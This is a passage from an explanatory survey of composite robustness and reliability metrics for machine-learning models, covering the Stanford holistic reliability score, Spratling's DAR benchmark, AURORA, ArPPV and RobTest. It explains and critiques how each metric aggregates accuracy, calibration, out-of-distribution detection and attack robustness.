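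Robustness tests predict one another better within one kind of change. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. They measured how much nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, changed the embedding. The models were generally not robust, and the measurements could predict how much accuracy a classifier built on the embeddings would lose. A developer could use these measurements to screen models for sensitivity to compression before building on them, but would still have to test separately for attacks and for pictures from a new country.

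## Averaging five properties into one score (Stanford, 2023)

A model's result on one robustness test often doesn't predict its result on another well, so a buyer needs several tests and a way to compare models with different strengths. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues at Stanford (2023) measured five properties of each model and converted each into a score intended to run from 0 to 1. They called the weighted average of these scores the holistic reliability score. Besides robustness, the five properties include whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it can recognise inputs it was never meant to handle.

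### Accuracy and two ratios

The first property is ordinary accuracy:

$$s_{\text{ID}}=p_{\text{ID}}$$

The second is robustness to distribution shift. The tester divides the accuracy p_i on each of N shifted datasets by the ordinary accuracy, then averages the ratios:

$$s_{\text{DS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{ID}}}$$

A model whose accuracy does not fall scores 1. Like effective robustness, the ratio is meant to separate robustness from general ability. The Stanford team used two real shifts from *WILDS* and, as a third shift, a set of artificial corruptions at the mildest of the five ImageNet-C severities. Random corruptions therefore have no score of their own, and with equal weights they account for a third of this property's score and a fifteenth of the total.

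Corso and colleagues averaged the three ratios instead of taking the worst because they wanted the top models to do well on all three shifts. An average doesn't ensure this, since a model with ratios of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 gets the same 0.8 as a model with a ratio of 0.8 on every shift.

The third property, adversarial robustness, is a similar ratio:

$$s_{\text{ADV}}=\frac{p_{\text{ADV}}}{p_{\text{ID}}}$$

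Here p_ADV is the accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255.

### Calibration

A classifier usually gives a probability, called its confidence, with each answer. The model is well calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Corso (2023) gives the example of a driving system that is 99% confident it can change lanes safely. If the system is well calibrated, 99% of such lane changes succeed. An overconfident model handles cases that it should have passed to a person.

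To measure calibration, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average difference:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Bin b contains n_b of the n answers. Suppose a sign classifier labels 100 signs with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then labels another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The first bin is off by 10 percentage points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.05.

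The calibration score averages this error over the ordinary data and the N shifted datasets:

$$s_{\text{CAL}}=1-\frac{1}{(N+1)\,\text{ECE}_{\max}}\Big[\text{ECE}_{\text{ID}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{ECE}_i\Big]$$

Corso and colleagues set ECE_max to 0.5, the error of a two-class model that is always fully confident and right half the time. An average ECE of 0.10 then gives a score of 0.8. With more classes, the error can exceed 0.5, which makes the score negative. A classifier of 182 animal species that was always 95% confident but right only 20% of the time would score −0.5.

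Developers can improve calibration after training by temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw outputs z by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

$$P(y_i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A T above 1 lowers the confidence of every answer. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the accuracy.

### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

A road sign classifier will label a picture of a cow as some road sign unless a separate check stops it. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging such inputs. It differs from coping with a distribution shift, where an input such as a foreign stop sign still has a correct label that the model should find. The boundary isn't always this clear. In Corso's driving example, a foreign city is a distribution shift, but the system should flag extreme weather missing from the training data. Light fog would then test how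 well the model copes with a distribution shift, while very dense fog would test out-of-distribution detection.

A detector gives each input a number for how familiar it seems, often based on the classifier's confidence. The usual measure of quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher number than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The fifth score averages the AUROC of four existing detectors:

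$$s_{\text{OOD}}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\text{AUROC}_i$$

The team reasoned that a model that does well with several detectors has features suited to detection in general. A manufacturer would probably install only the best detector, so the average across detectors can understate how well a model performs in use.

For unfamiliar inputs, Corso and colleagues used pictures from their other tasks, microscope images of cells, and pure noise. A wild-animal classifier therefore had to reject satellite images and tissue samples. The researchers acknowledge that these inputs may not match those in actual use. A camera in a forest, for example, is more likely to photograph an unknown species or have a dirty lens.

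The holistic reliability score is the weighted average of the five:

$$s_{\text{HR}}=w_{\text{ID}}s_{\text{ID}}+w_{\text{DS}}s_{\text{DS}}+w_{\text{ADV}}s_{\text{ADV}}+w_{\text{CAL}}s_{\text{CAL}}+w_{\text{OOD}}s_{\text{OOD}}$$

All experiments used weights of 0.2.

### 521 models on three tasks

The team evaluated 234 existing models from the *WILDS* project and trained another 287. The models covered three tasks:

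- iWildCam: recognising 182 animal species in pictures from automatic cameras, with different cameras in the training and test data
- FMoW: assigning satellite images to 62 types of land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards
- Camelyon17: finding tumours in tissue from hospitals outside the training data.

The team measured ordinary accuracy on 1,024 pictures but attacked only 128, so accuracy under attack has a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points. On Camelyon17, all models were more than 70% accurate, so the team rescaled accuracy there so that 70% scores 0 and 100% scores 1. An improvement from 90% to 93% therefore adds 0.10 to the accuracy score on Camelyon17 but only 0.03 on the other tasks.

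| Method | Change in the holistic score | Properties affected |
|---|---|---|
| ensembles of up to five models | about +0.12 | all improved except detection |
| varied image distortions in training (RandAugment, AugMix) | about +0.08 | all improved except ordinary accuracy |
| fine-tuning of large pretrained models | about +0.08 | mainly shift, calibration and detection |
| adversarial training | smaller or less consistent | adversarial robustness rose; accuracy often fell slightly |
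| training that takes account of groups in the data | no consistent gain | slightly better calibration on iWildCam |

A rise of 0.12 in the average means the five property scores rose by 0.6 in total. All five might have improved a little, or one might have improved a lot.

The comparison uses only the best model made with each method and the best ordinary model, so a method that the team tried more often had more chances to produce a high score. The ensembles had a further advantage because each one reported was the best of 50 random combinations, chosen by its loss on validation data. The procedure also tuned the scale of the outputs, so even an "ensemble" of one model had temperature scaling applied. Part of the 0.12 may therefore come from selection and better calibration rather than from combining models.

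Only adversarial training consistently produced high adversarial robustness, but on iWildCam it lowered ordinary accuracy and robustness to shifts. On Camelyon17, fine-tuning improved the other properties but made the models much easier to attack. In an average, a gain in one property offsets an equal loss in another.

### Do the properties improve together?

To see whether one property predicts another, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training method, subtracted each group's mean from its scores, and calculated correlations across the pooled models. For most pairs of properties, R² was below 0.2, so one property accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The main exception on all three tasks was a positive relation between robustness to shifts and calibration, mostly among the fine-tuned models. Ordinary accuracy had a weak negative relation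 with adversarial robustness.

The team concluded that the properties are largely independent, so selecting a model for accuracy does little to ensure the other four. However, an R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, and subtracting the group means removes the effects of the training methods. If fine-tuning improved calibration and robustness to shifts by the same amount in every model, this analysis would show no relation between the two. The two ratios that divide by accuracy may also add a negative relation, because a test sample that happens to be easy makes the measured accuracy too high and those ratios too low.

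Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic result in *Beyond Accuracy*, which compared 326 ImageNet models on nine properties, including model size and how evenly accuracy is spread over the classes. They calculated rank correlations across all the models without subtracting group means. Most properties improved together, and more accurate models tended to be more robust to attacks, but there was no significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions or new domains. Their analysis roughly matches the situation of a buyer choosing from all available models, while the Stanford analysis is closer to that of a developer comparing versions trained by one method.

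### How the ratios behave

A ratio measures how much of its accuracy a model keeps, however low that accuracy is. In an invented example, one sign classifier falls from 50% accuracy on domestic signs to 48% on foreign ones, and another falls from 90% to 72%. The first scores 0.96 for robustness to shift and the second 0.80, although the second reads far more foreign signs correctly. The holistic score offsets this by also including accuracy. The two properties together give the first classifier 0.50 + 0.96 = 1.46 and the second 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70.

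The compensation can fail, and improving a model can then lower its score. This could happen if a developer raised a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 80% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 70% under the shifts and 40% under attack.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| shift ratio | 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 | 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.778 |
| attack ratio | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.500 | 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.444 |
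| sum | 2.175 | 2.122 |

With the same calibration and detection, the holistic score falls by about 0.01. If *a* is the ordinary accuracy, *b* the average accuracy under the shifts and *c* the accuracy under attack, a small rise in *a* alone lowers the score whenever b + c is greater than a². Robust models easily meet this condition. Expected risk, by contrast, never rises when a model makes fewer errors in one scenario and no more in the others.

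A model can also score well under these formulas by never reacting to its input. If half the tissue samples everywhere contain tumours, a program that labels every sample "no tumour" with 50% confidence has an accuracy of 0.5. No shift or attack makes it worse, so both ratios are 1. Its calibration score is also 1, because its confidence matches how often it is right. Its detection score is 0.5, the same as guessing, so its average is 0.80. The stretched accuracy scale used on Camelyon17 would lower its accuracy score to −0.67 and its average to 0.57. That is a good reason to use such a scale, but the team used it only for that task.

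The shift ratio can also exceed 1 if a model does better on the shifted pictures. In Hesse and colleagues' study, which uses a similar ratio, one version of CLIP scored 1.04 on a group of datasets that includes sketches and other renditions.

### Average, geometric mean and minimum

In an invented example with equal weights, a model that scores 0.9 on four properties and 0 under attack averages 0.72, while a model that scores 0.7 on all five averages 0.70. The geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five scores) and the minimum both rank the second model higher. The table shows how the first model's result changes as its attack score rises.

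| Attack score, with 0.9 on the other four | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The uneven model has a higher average than the steady one at any attack score. Its geometric mean matches the steady model's when its attack score is about 0.26, but its minimum matches only at 0.7.

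The geometric mean is very sensitive near zero. The uneven model would score 0 if it failed on all 128 attacked pictures but 0.36 if it got one right, and one picture is too little evidence to base a purchase on. The geometric mean also doesn't reveal the flaw in the program that ignores its input, which scores 0.76.

The minimum reflects only the weakest property, so a model that scores 0.7 on all five ties with one that scores 0.7 on one and 1.0 on the rest. It also compares quantities that have no common scale. Guessing scores 0.5 on detection, while accuracy under attack can easily be zero, so detection will rarely be the minimum even when it is useless. The average also has a scale problem, because ECE_max is 0.5 and so one percentage point of calibration error lowers the score as much as a loss of two points of ordinary accuracy. That weighting isn't based on how much harm each does.

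An average can also hide a zero within a single property. *GF-Score* (2026) calculates certified robustness separately for each class of picture. Two ImageNet models had positive overall scores even though at least one class had no certified robustness. A positive overall score therefore doesn't show that a model is protected on an important class, such as stop signs. Models that were more robust overall also tended to vary more between classes.

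Hesse and colleagues deal with unequal scales by expressing each result as a distance from the average model:

$$\text{QUBA}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9}w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of property i, calculated without the top and bottom tenth of the models. Standardizing the properties puts them in the same units, but it makes the importance of each property depend on how much existing models differ in it. If ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 points and accuracy under attack had one of 20, a point of ordinary accuracy would count five times as much as a point of accuracy under attack when the two are weighted equally. By default, the three kinds of robustness share a weight of 1 out of a total of 6, so robustness to attacks makes up one eighteenth of the score and the number of parameters one sixth.

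### The missing weights and thresholds

Corso and colleagues write that how much each property matters should depend on the application. They use equal weights in their analysis. They also warn that a single number loses detail and isn't a comprehensive measure of reliability. As with weighted scenarios, the choice of weights can change the ranking. In the example of the two models, the steady one overtakes the uneven one if the weight of attacks rises from 20% to 23%.

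The team sets no level at which a model is good enough, explaining that acceptable failure rates depend on the setting. Aviation rules can require fewer than one failure in a billion hours, while medicine accepts much higher rates if the alternative treatment is also risky. A holistic score of 0.8 can't be compared with either limit, because it isn't a failure rate. The test sets are also far too small to show that a model meets the aviation limit. Even 1,024 pictures without an error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

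The five properties do not include fairness, privacy or interpretability, though the team says other researchers could add them if they find a way to measure them. The team also points out that safety is a property of a complete system in its setting. For future work, it suggests realistic challenge problems in which engineers build a whole system around a model and then work out how reliable each part has to be. The thresholds would be based on the system's requirements rather than on what current models achieve.

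### One metric for every kind of data

An alternative is to use the same measure for everything from the start. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023; published in *Neural Networks* in 2025) does this for five types of images.

The measure builds on *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), which argues that a system should reject the inputs its classifier would get wrong and keep those it would get right, however unusual they look. Each picture then has one of four outcomes:

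| | Classifier's label is right | Classifier's label is wrong, or no right label exists |
|---|---|---|
| system accepts the picture | correct (TP) | error (FP) |
| system rejects the picture | error (FN) | correct (TN) |

The detection accuracy rate, or DAR, is the percentage of correct outcomes:

$$\text{DAR}=100\cdot\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN}$$

The system rejects a picture if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Spratling sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the ordinary test pictures that the classifier labels correctly, then keeps it fixed for all other data. Many detection studies use a different threshold for each kind of unfamiliar input, which is impossible in deployment because nobody can tell in advance which kind will arrive.

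The benchmark covers classifiers trained on any of seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to deal with:

- the ordinary test pictures
- the same pictures with artificial corruptions at every severity
- the same pictures under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5
- pictures of things outside its ten classes, such as textures and house numbers
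- unrecognisable pictures, such as scrambled pixels, random blobs and noise.

The final score is the unweighted mean over the five types. Spratling averages over types rather than datasets so that adding more datasets of unfamiliar images doesn't give those images more weight in the score.

Five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 illustrate how much depends on how the results are combined. PixMix blends training pictures with patterns such as fractals, and RegMixup adds blends of two training pictures. The first five columns of figures and the mean come from Spratling, and the geometric mean and minimum are calculated from those five columns.

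| Training | Ordinary | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown classes | Unrecognisable | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 41.7 | 3.6 |
| noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 58.0 | **29.6** |
| adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 13.3 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | **74.3** | 52.2 | 5.6 |
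| RegMixup | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 | **58.9** | 14.8 |

A different model ranks first under each of the three rules. The adversarially trained network doesn't rank first under any of them, although it performs by far the best under attack.

Each result is the share of pictures handled correctly, so a user can weight the results by how often each type of picture occurs. If a camera's pictures were all either ordinary or attacked, PixMix would handle more of them correctly than adversarial training as long as attacked pictures made up less than about 10.5% of the total. This calculation doesn't work for the Stanford properties because they include calibration, which isn't a type of picture and so has no frequency.

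Spratling also tested leading models from the RobustBench rankings, downloaded in November 2024. On CIFAR-100, the top model for ℓ∞ attacks wrongly accepted about 94% of the unrecognisable pictures, so an attacker could fool it with random images, which are easy to make. The best of the six RobustBench models tested on CIFAR-100 had a mean of 60.3, below the 64.6 of a small ResNet-18 trained with PixMix. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against ℓ2 attacks had the highest mean, 77.4. Spratling interprets this as meaning that the best models would respond correctly to just over 77% of the data they might encounter. That holds only if attacks and unrecognisable pictures each make up a fifth of the data, which would be true for few cameras.

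DAR, the common unit, counts a rejection as fully correct if the classifier would have been wrong, even though a car that rejects a stop sign still lacks the information that it has to stop. For example, a hypothetical classifier that is right on 60% of ordinary pictures, accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects all of its errors has a DAR of 57 + 40 = 97%. A second classifier that is right on 95% of pictures, with the same acceptance rate for right answers, but rejects none of its errors has a DAR of only 90.25%, although it gives a correct answer for 90% of pictures and the first does so for 57%. Which of them is safer depends on how harmful a rejection is, for example whether a driver is ready to take over. A loss with separate values for a wrong answer and a rejection would account for this.

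RegMixup's ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% at both budgets, so its DAR of 14.8% came entirely from rejecting pictures it would have misread. AutoAttack searches for any wrong answer, regardless of the classifier's confidence. An attacker who knew the threshold could search for confident errors instead, which might well eliminate the 14.8%.

The threshold affects the ranking too. When Spratling raised the share of accepted pictures from 95% to 99%, PixMix stayed first on CIFAR-10, but the ordinary network fell from third to last and its mean dropped from 63.0 to 48.1. The benchmark also leaves out two things that the Stanford score includes. It doesn't measure calibration, so a model whose confidence figures are all far too high can still do well if they are in the right order. And its pictures with known labels are all standard test pictures, either unaltered or altered by a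 program, so a sign classifier could get a high score without being tested on pictures from roads abroad.

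## Combined scores for driving, tabular data and language models

Researchers built most of the scores described so far for image classifiers. Small changes to an image usually don't change what it shows, so a stop sign with slightly brighter pixels is still a stop sign. Changes to other kinds of data are more restricted. A bank customer's marital status can't change by 3%, a car can't jump sideways, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A testing procedure for all kinds of data therefore needs a separate definition of the possible changes for each field.

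### Driving: three shifts from one dataset

A self-driving car has to predict where the road users around it will go. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, test such predictors for distribution shift without collecting new data. They start with about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One function, *c*, describes each scene *s* by a chosen property, and a second function, *f*, uses the description to decide where the scene goes:

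$$f(c(s))\in\{\text{seen},\ \text{unseen}\}$$

The model trains on 70% of the scenes. It is then tested on another 15% that resemble the training scenes, to measure its ordinary performance, and on the unusual 15% held out using *f*, to measure its performance under the shift. All scenes come from the same collection, so the recording equipment and file format don't vary.

| Benchmark | Held-out scenes |
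|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | scenes with the most road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the car, with those road users deleted |
| EgoSafeShift | scenes with the highest scores for safety relevance, such as several vehicles crossing the car's path |
| Environments | road layouts that differ most clearly from the rest, mainly long straight roads |

A fourth split, chosen at random, serves as the comparison without a shift.

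BackgroundAgents combines a distribution shift with a random corruption that deletes road users. None of the benchmarks includes attacks. Navarro and colleagues point out that attacks on trajectory predictors usually simulate other drivers, who may move implausibly, so an error under attack may not reveal a real weakness.

They use five error measures. Three are based on the distance between the actual path and the closest of six predicted paths. The fourth is the share of scenes in which every prediction misses by more than a set distance. The fifth is the collision rate, the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. For each measure *m*, they divide the error of a reference model by the error of the tested model, so a ratio above 1 means that the tested model is better:

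$$\rho=\frac{m(\text{reference})}{m(\text{model})}\qquad r_b=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}}\,\rho_{\text{unseen}}}\qquad R=\frac{1}{3}\sum_b r_b$$

The score r_b covers one benchmark, and R is the average over the three.

The score measures quality when the reference is a naive predictor that uses only the car's past movement, without a map or data on other road users. It measures stability when the reference is the tested model's own result on the random split.

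In BackgroundAgents, for example, the naive predictor's error at the end of the path was 11.36 metres on seen scenes and 12.76 on unseen ones. The Wayformer model's errors were 2.43 and 2.94 metres. The ratios of the naive predictor's errors to Wayformer's are 4.68 and 4.33, and their geometric mean is 4.51. Wayformer's collision ratio was only 0.66, because its predicted paths came too close to other road users more often than the naive predictor's did. The average over all five measures is 3.10.

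Calculated from the published results for each benchmark, the overall scores are:

| Model | Parameters | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR (reduced version) | 27.2 million | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| naive predictor | 0.6 million | 1.00 | 1.03 |

### Why the weakest predictor looks stable

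The naive predictor has the lowest quality and the highest stability. Navarro and colleagues explain that a weak predictor may degrade little because its performance was already poor. For example, an unfamiliar map doesn't affect the output of a program that ignores maps.

Wayformer looks less robust than the naive predictor when the increase in error is given as a percentage. On the risky scenes of EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's final error was 11% higher than on seen scenes, compared with 3% for the naive predictor. But Wayformer's error rose by 0.24 metres, less than the naive predictor's 0.33 metres.

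The naive predictor's first place also depends on one benchmark. In Environments, its stability was 1.19, because its errors in metres were about a quarter lower than on the random split. Without that benchmark, its average would be 0.95, and it would rank fourth of five. The lower errors are odd, since they occurred on both seen and unseen scenes, which together should make up the same collection as the random split. Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shift, but they trained each model only once per benchmark, so luck in training could also have contributed.

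The stability score can also hide a decline. On EgoSafeShift, four of Wayformer's five error measures were higher on the held-out risky scenes than on the test scenes of the random split, yet its score was 1.03, which suggests that it did better with the shift than without it. Moving the risky scenes out of the seen group made that group easier, and the gain there offset the loss on the unseen scenes in the geometric mean. The average ratio for the unseen scenes alone is 0.99.

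The quality score can favor a model that collides more often. On the risky scenes, the collision rate was 6.6% for Wayformer, 5.3% for the naive predictor and 3.2% for AutoBot. Wayformer still has the highest quality score because three of the five measures are based on distance, while collisions have a weight of only 20%. AutoBot would overtake it if the weight of collisions rose to about 44%. AutoBot might therefore be the better choice for a car maker, even though it ranks second in quality and last in stability.

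Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a reference is difficult. A predictor that assumes constant speed and direction would be easier to interpret than their naive network, but it performs so badly that differences between good models would be less informative.

### Impossible records in tabular data

Tables often store a category as several columns of zeros and ones. A network record, for example, might have one column for each protocol, with a 1 in the column that applies. An attack designed for pixels changes these columns freely, as if they were brightness values.

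Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built AURORA, a tool for testing the robustness of models that use tabular data. They tried it on a model that classifies network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of intrusion. The model uses two numbers, the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets, and two categories, the protocol and the state of the connection. It classified 99.3% of the 1,000 test records correctly. After an attack designed for images, columns that should contain only 0 or 1 held values up to 247,739, and the average record was in about eight connection states at once.

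AURORA treats a record as invalid if a category column contains anything but 0 or 1, or if a category doesn't have exactly one active value. It also offers modified attacks that repair each record afterwards by rounding numbers that must be whole and keeping only the highest value in each category.

A valid record can still be unrealistic, so AURORA measures how far it has moved from the original. The distance combines the scaled change in the numbers with the count of changed category columns. Switching one category counts as 2, because one column changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The largest distance that still counts as plausible is

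$$T=2C+\sum_j|\text{median}(X_j)|$$

where C is the number of categories and the sum covers the scaled numeric columns. For the intrusion detector, T was about 4.03, and 4 of that comes from the two categories.

If a record's distance exceeds T by *x*, AURORA reduces the weight of the attack result:

$$w=\begin{cases}1 & x=0\\[2pt] 1-0.9\,x/T & 0<x\le T\\[2pt] \dfrac{T}{20x-10T} & x>T\end{cases}$$

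The weight falls to 0.1 at twice the permitted distance, T, and then approaches zero. One image-style attack changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but its typical distance was 147, which gives a weight of about 0.0014 and an adjusted result of 0.12%. Breaking validity rules adds to a record's distance only if that distance already exceeds T, so an impossible record close to the original could keep its full weight.

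These checks also miss some impossible combinations, such as UDP traffic with a reset connection, since UDP has no connections to reset. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work. The tool doesn't check whether a record's label is still correct after an attack alters the record. For one of the repaired attacks, the typical distance was 4.0, which means both the protocol and the connection state had changed. An intrusion might no longer work after such a change, so classifying the traffic as harmless could be right.

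### One score for the intrusion detector

AURORA combines three percentages into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score}=100-\frac{S+M+D}{3}$$

S is the share of records that the attacker gets classified under a chosen label, here "harmless". M is the share of predictions that change. D is the relative loss of accuracy. AURORA adjusts S and M, but not D, for distance. The standard score averages over all attacks, while the worst-case score uses the highest value of each percentage.

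| Attacks used | Standard score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| suited to tabular data | 65 ("robust") | 13 ("not robust") |
| original image-style versions | 83 ("very robust") | 73 ("robust") |

A2PM, an attack made for tabular data, was the strongest in the first row and changed 89.2% of the predictions in 0.17 seconds. Its targeted version made the model classify 84.5% of the intrusions as harmless. These results explain the worst-case score of 13.

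The standard score of 65 depends on which attacks are included. One attack never succeeded, but AURORA included its zeros in the average. Recalculating the score from the published results gives about 66 with this attack and 54 without it, and a score of 54 would lower the rating to "moderately robust". A tester could therefore make any model look better by adding attacks that don't work on it.

The second row is more worrying, because invalid tests produced the higher scores. Silva and colleagues warn that a user may misjudge a model by testing it wrongly, and they advise against treating the 83 as an absolute evaluation. The formula causes the problem because it gives an impossible record almost no weight, so the record affects the score as if the model had classified it correctly. If AURORA also adjusted D, the worst-case score in the second row would be close to 100. With no adjustment,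 it would be about 12, almost the same as the 13 from suitable attacks. Discarding invalid records, and reporting no result if none remain, would prevent invalid tests from raising the score.

The three percentages also overlap. Since the model was right almost every time before the attack, nearly every changed prediction was a new error. For the strongest attack, M was 89.2% and D was 88.6%, so the score counts most errors twice. M and D also give missed intrusions and false alarms the same weight.

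### Random changes to credit data

A 2024 method from the bank Wells Fargo uses random changes instead of attacks. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, change each record *K* times and measure how much the model's prediction ŷ moves:

$$\text{ArPPV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_{ik}-\hat y_i)^2}$$

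The square root gives the typical change for one record, and the outer sum averages it over all *n* records. A lower result means the predictions change less.

For numeric columns, the method adds normally distributed noise whose size is a stated percentage of each column's standard deviation. The noise follows the correlations in the data, so noise that raises one month's bill usually raises the next month's too. The method then rounds columns that hold whole numbers and can limit values to the range in the original data. An adaptive version adds less noise where many customers have similar values.

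Categories have no natural distance, so the method derives one from the average outcome in each category. In the Taiwanese credit card data that Prakash R and colleagues used, the default rate was 25.6% for customers who finished at high school, 23.5% for those with a university education, 19.7% for those with a graduate degree and 7.7% for the category "others". The method sets the largest difference, between high school and "others", to 1. On that scale, university is 0.12 from high school and 0.21 from graduate school. The test allows only changes that have a small enough total distance and result in a combination of categories found in the training data. A similar rule in AURORA would reject UDP traffic with a reset connection, unless the training data contained such an error.

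The distance limit can prevent a test from ever changing a category. The main test allowed a total distance of 0.6 across three categories (sex, education and marital status). The two values for sex in the data are a distance of 1 apart, so the test could never change a customer's sex. It also couldn't change a customer from single to married, because those values are about 0.97 apart. Prakash R and colleagues argue that changing a customer's sex isn't a small perturbation and that testers should be cautious with such changes. But a bank that wants to know whether its model depends on sex needs a different test or a higher limit.

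They compared a linear model, boosted decision trees and a neural network. The figures below are for changes to the numeric columns only, with noise of 5% of a standard deviation. AUC is again the AUROC, here measuring how well a model distinguishes customers who defaulted from those who did not.

| Model | AUC on test data | ArPPV, ordinary noise | ArPPV, adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear model | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
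| boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.159 |
| neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.149 |

The ranking is the same in both columns of ArPPV, but the adaptive figures are less than a third of those in the other column. Two tests that both report a noise level of 5% therefore may not be comparable. When the test also changed the categories, the neural network became the least stable model because it relied on the categories more than the other models did.

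Prakash R and colleagues compared accuracy and stability side by side, without a composite score, and preferred the boosted trees, which had the best predictions and were not much less stable than the linear model. ArPPV alone would be a poor guide because, like the Stanford ratios, it gives a perfect score to a model that ignores its input. ArPPV also has no upper limit, so they recommend it for comparing models, not for deciding whether a single model is stable enough.

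### Changing a text without changing its meaning

In text, a perturbation is a fair test only if the correct answer stays the same. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* describes an attack that changed "I love" to "I hate" in a film review and counted the model's new answer as an error, even though it was correct.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) presented RobTest, a tool for testing text classifiers with eight kinds of change. Three alter characters through typing errors, look-alike characters or spellings that sound the same. Three alter words by substituting synonyms, substituting other words that fit the context, or changing grammatical endings. Of the last two, one rearranges the sentence and the other adds something irrelevant to it. The tool labels each kind according to whether ordinary users or attackers would produce it. The three character-level changes have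 both labels, since a typing error can be an accident or an attempt to get past a filter.

RobTest creates at least 100 altered versions of each text at every level of change. It reports the average share of versions that the model classifies correctly, and the share of texts for which the model classifies every version correctly. For mild typing errors, the first figure, which reflects expected risk, was high, and the second, which reflects worst-case risk, was much lower.

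Three annotators then judged whether altered texts that had fooled a model kept their original meaning and correct label. They examined 50 texts for each kind and level of alteration.

| Change | Valid at level 0.05 | Valid at level 0.3 | Valid at level 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| typing errors by an attacker | 96% | 26% | 2% |
| synonyms | 44% | 20% | 14% |
| grammatical endings | 100% | 100% | 98% |
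| irrelevant addition | 98% | 94% | 64% |

Even at the mildest level, more than half of the successful synonym changes were invalid. If a model misclassified 30 of 100 reviews with swapped synonyms (an invented figure), a validity of 44% would mean that only about 13 of the 30 were real errors.

Chen and colleagues try to correct for this by giving milder changes more weight. They start with the result θ₁ at the strongest level and update it step by step towards the mildest:

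$$V_1=\theta_1\qquad V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

With five levels and their setting of β = 0.5, the mildest level has half the weight, the next has a quarter, and the strongest has a sixteenth. They advise a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to emphasise strong changes. In their formula, lowering β does the opposite, since β = 0.2 would give the mildest level 80% of the weight.

The correction also uses the same weights for every kind of change, even though synonyms are mostly invalid at the level with the largest weight and nearly all changed endings are valid at the level with the smallest. Chen and colleagues suggest that later versions could use the annotators' ratings as weights.

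The levels also have different units. For typing errors by an attacker, 0.3 means that 30% of the characters have changed, and for synonyms, 30% of the words. For rearranged sentences, it is a distance between two numerical representations of the text. RobTest shows the eight results on a chart and doesn't combine them into a total.

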